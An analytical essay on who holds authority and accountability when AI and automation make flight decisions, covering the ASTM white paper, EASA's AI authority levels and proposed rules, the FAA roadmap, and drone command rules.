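The MAX cases weaken the claim that pilots always end up with the blame. But blame shifted towards Boeing after a second crash, a congressional inquiry and the release of internal messages. After a single accident with fewer records, Muilenburg's explanation might have been accepted for much longer.

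### When software makes the airline's decisions

Traditionally, an airline's staff have made the operational decisions and manufacturers have supplied the equipment. That division is harder to maintain when the manufacturer's software decides where to divert. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues from the standards organisation ASTM, examines who should answer for such decisions.

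ASTM defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry out a task, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what was done. Beller and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean something close to ASTM's "accountability". Under the ASTM definitions, people can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

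Blanks and colleagues expect the operator, such as an airline, to remain accountable. The operator buys, configures and maintains the automation and writes the procedures for using it. They compare this with maintenance, which airlines often outsource. The airline must still make sure that the repair shop follows its approved procedures.

The comparison works only if the airline can check the automation as it checks the repair shop. An airline can send an inspector to read the shop's records, but it may be unable to tell why a system that learned from data chose one airport over another. Blanks and colleagues therefore say that operators would need some understanding of how the automation makes decisions, and a way to make it follow their procedures. Manufacturers would have to define its limits.

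The white paper raises the possibility that operators and manufacturers will share accountability, but doesn't propose how to divide it. Dividing it could be difficult if procedures move into software. An airline that finds a dangerous procedure today can issue new instructions to its pilots. If the procedure is in the software, the airline may have to wait for the manufacturer to change it, while remaining accountable for every flight. A workable contract would have to specify who can suspend the function and how quickly the manufacturer must respond.

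Some of the contributors work for companies developing autonomous aircraft, including Wing and Wisk. Wing both builds and operates its delivery drones, so it is accountable in either role. The division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator matters more to an airline that buys its automation from another company.

### Europe's levels of AI authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the person using them keeps. EASA's *Concept Paper* Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 in detail and outlines Level 3. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, adds Level 0. Together they give this scale:

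| Level | What the AI does | What the person can oversee or override |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision | There is no AI decision to override |
| 1A: augmentation | Improves the information that the user sees | The user keeps full authority |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user choose between options | The user decides, and can reject a suggestion |
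| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions under the user's direction, and may select them | The user can check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions fairly independently and reallocates tasks with the user | The user can intervene in every action but has only partial authority |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions | After an alert, the user can override selected decisions when safety or security requires it |
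| 3B: non-supervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions with no user involved | Nobody can override it during the operation |

EASA defines authority here as the ability to make decisions without the other side's approval. At Level 2A, an assistant might set up the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land. At Level 2B, a "virtual co-pilot" might talk with the pilot, share an understanding of the flight and take over some decisions. In EASA's example for Level 3A, a person supervising a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight after an alert.

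Unlike Sheridan's ten levels, EASA's do not distinguish between systems that ask first and systems that act unless stopped. Level 2A includes both an assistant that waits for the pilot's decision and a system that decides to continue an automatic landing while the pilot can still choose to go around. If the pilot does nothing, only the second lands the aircraft. Two systems at the same level can therefore make very different demands on a busy pilot.

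EASA also classifies each system by the highest level it can reach, even if it usually operates at a lower one, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. This prevents a manufacturer from choosing requirements to suit the system's lowest-level mode. Because the level is fixed, a pilot cannot tell from it how much authority the system has at a given moment.

Under Issue 02, only systems that use machine learning receive a level. The A321's alpha protection follows fixed rules, so it would not receive one, although the pilots could not override it with the stick. The scale measures only the authority of machine-learning software, and other software in the same cockpit may have more.

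Issue 02 holds the user accountable throughout Levels 1 and 2. This is straightforward at Level 1, where the user makes the decisions. It is harder to justify at Level 2B, where the pilot is fully accountable for a flight but has only partial authority over it. The right to intervene narrows that gap if the pilot has the time and information to use it. Otherwise, Level 2B could produce the crumple zone that Elish describes. EASA says that accountability at Level 3 will need separate consideration.

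### What the European proposals require

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. The notice sets out detailed specifications for Level 1 and 2 AI, and EASA says it responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Article 108 brings the Act's requirements into aviation through EASA's own rules.

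EASA's three-month consultation has ended, but its proposal is not yet binding. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The new rules would affect manufacturers, aircraft operators, aircrew and training organisations, among others, according to EASA's terms of reference.

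The proposal builds on Issue 02, whose objectives show what EASA expects of a developer:

- Oversight: describe how the person and the AI divide the tasks, including when the AI does not perform as expected. Explanations must reach the user at a useful time and in suitable detail.
- Override: at Level 2, let the user intervene in every action.
- Training: state what skills and training the design assumes the users have. Representatives of those users should take part in design and testing.

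EASA's November 2025 slides, which ICAO published, list the risk that users will lose skills and the need to adapt training to AI. In its 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

Compliance with human oversight requirements is hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with real users, which are expensive and depend on the setting. A checklist can confirm that a cockpit has an override button, but only a test can show whether a tired pilot with three other alerts would press it in time. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, so a European regulator has good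 reason to ask for user tests wherever a late override could be fatal.

EASA's Issue 02 guidance would also at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply to the most safety-critical functions. It covers only models that stop learning before approval. In practice, these limits may protect pilots more than the right to override does, because they keep the least predictable software out of the functions that leave the least time to intervene.

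On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) says that the user in Level 3 operations may be "either remotely present, or not present". Comments closed on 12 August, and in September EASA still called the document a proposed issue. Even a final version would be guidance rather than law.

An unsigned blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate system imitates a human monitor. The post presents both as ways to satisfy Article 14.

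Delegating oversight to a second system fits Article 14 awkwardly, because the article calls for oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. The second system may catch errors in the first, provided the two do not share the same faulty data or assumptions, but it could not be accountable for missing one. To satisfy the article's wording, a person would have to supervise the second system or be able to stop the whole operation.

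Pilots' associations want a firmer limit. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) reports on a joint position paper in which the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA insist on keeping human authority. If AI may only support a pilot's decisions, Level 3 is ruled out for airliners and Level 2B is doubtful.

### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a plan to work through the existing certification system, start with lower-risk uses and draw on standards written with industry. It does not sort systems into levels of authority. An autopilot that used machine learning would still need a quick disengagement control, because section 25.1329 applies to the autopilot's function, regardless of how its software works.

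The FAA also advises against treating AI as a person. It regards AI as a tool and keeps responsibility with people, while EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and refers to the pilot and the machine as members of a team. The practical difference is small for now, since EASA also keeps the person accountable at that level. But after an accident, calling the machine a teammate could draw attention to its errors and away from the people who designed it.

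Both agencies treat systems that keep learning in service separately from those whose behaviour is fixed before approval. The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learning" from "learned" AI, and EASA's Issue 02 excludes learning AI. The agencies differ mainly in how much a manufacturer knows in advance. Under EASA's levels, it knows early that a Level 2 system must let the pilot intervene in every action. The FAA's approach is more flexible, but a manufacturer may have to work out with the agency what kind of override a new function needs.

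### Final authority with no pilot aboard

American law requires a pilot in command for small drones, but that person is on the ground. Section 107.19 of the federal regulations makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and gives them final authority over it. The pilot must also be able to direct the drone to follow the rules. Section 91.3, which covers pilots aboard an aircraft, has no matching requirement.

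A remote pilot can't intervene when the radio link fails. Intervening also becomes harder when one person supervises many aircraft, and operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator were overloaded with only four. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different arrangement for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a traditional pilot's licence. Responsibility would rest mainly with the organisation, which can decide how many drones each coordinator watches.

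European drone rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. They exclude such flights from the lowest-risk category, where drones fly without prior authorisation, but authorities can still approve them in higher-risk categories. Allowing these flights is hard to reconcile with a 2023 EASA opinion, quoted by Blanks and colleagues, that "a human is always in command".

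Blanks and colleagues suggest separating control from command. Automation could do all the flying while a person kept the power to make command decisions, above all whether to break a rule in an emergency. Current American rules give that power to the pilot in command, not to the operator as an organisation. If nobody is in command during the flight, the operator might specify emergency actions beforehand and have the regulator approve them. A drone with a failing battery could then land in a prohibited area because its operator had planned for that case.

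Once the regulator has approved such an action, it is an ordinary procedure and no longer a decision to break the rules. The operator has used its authority before take-off, much as a pilot does with a PACT contract. In an emergency that nobody planned for, the operator is still accountable, but at Level 3B no person has final authority over what the aircraft does.
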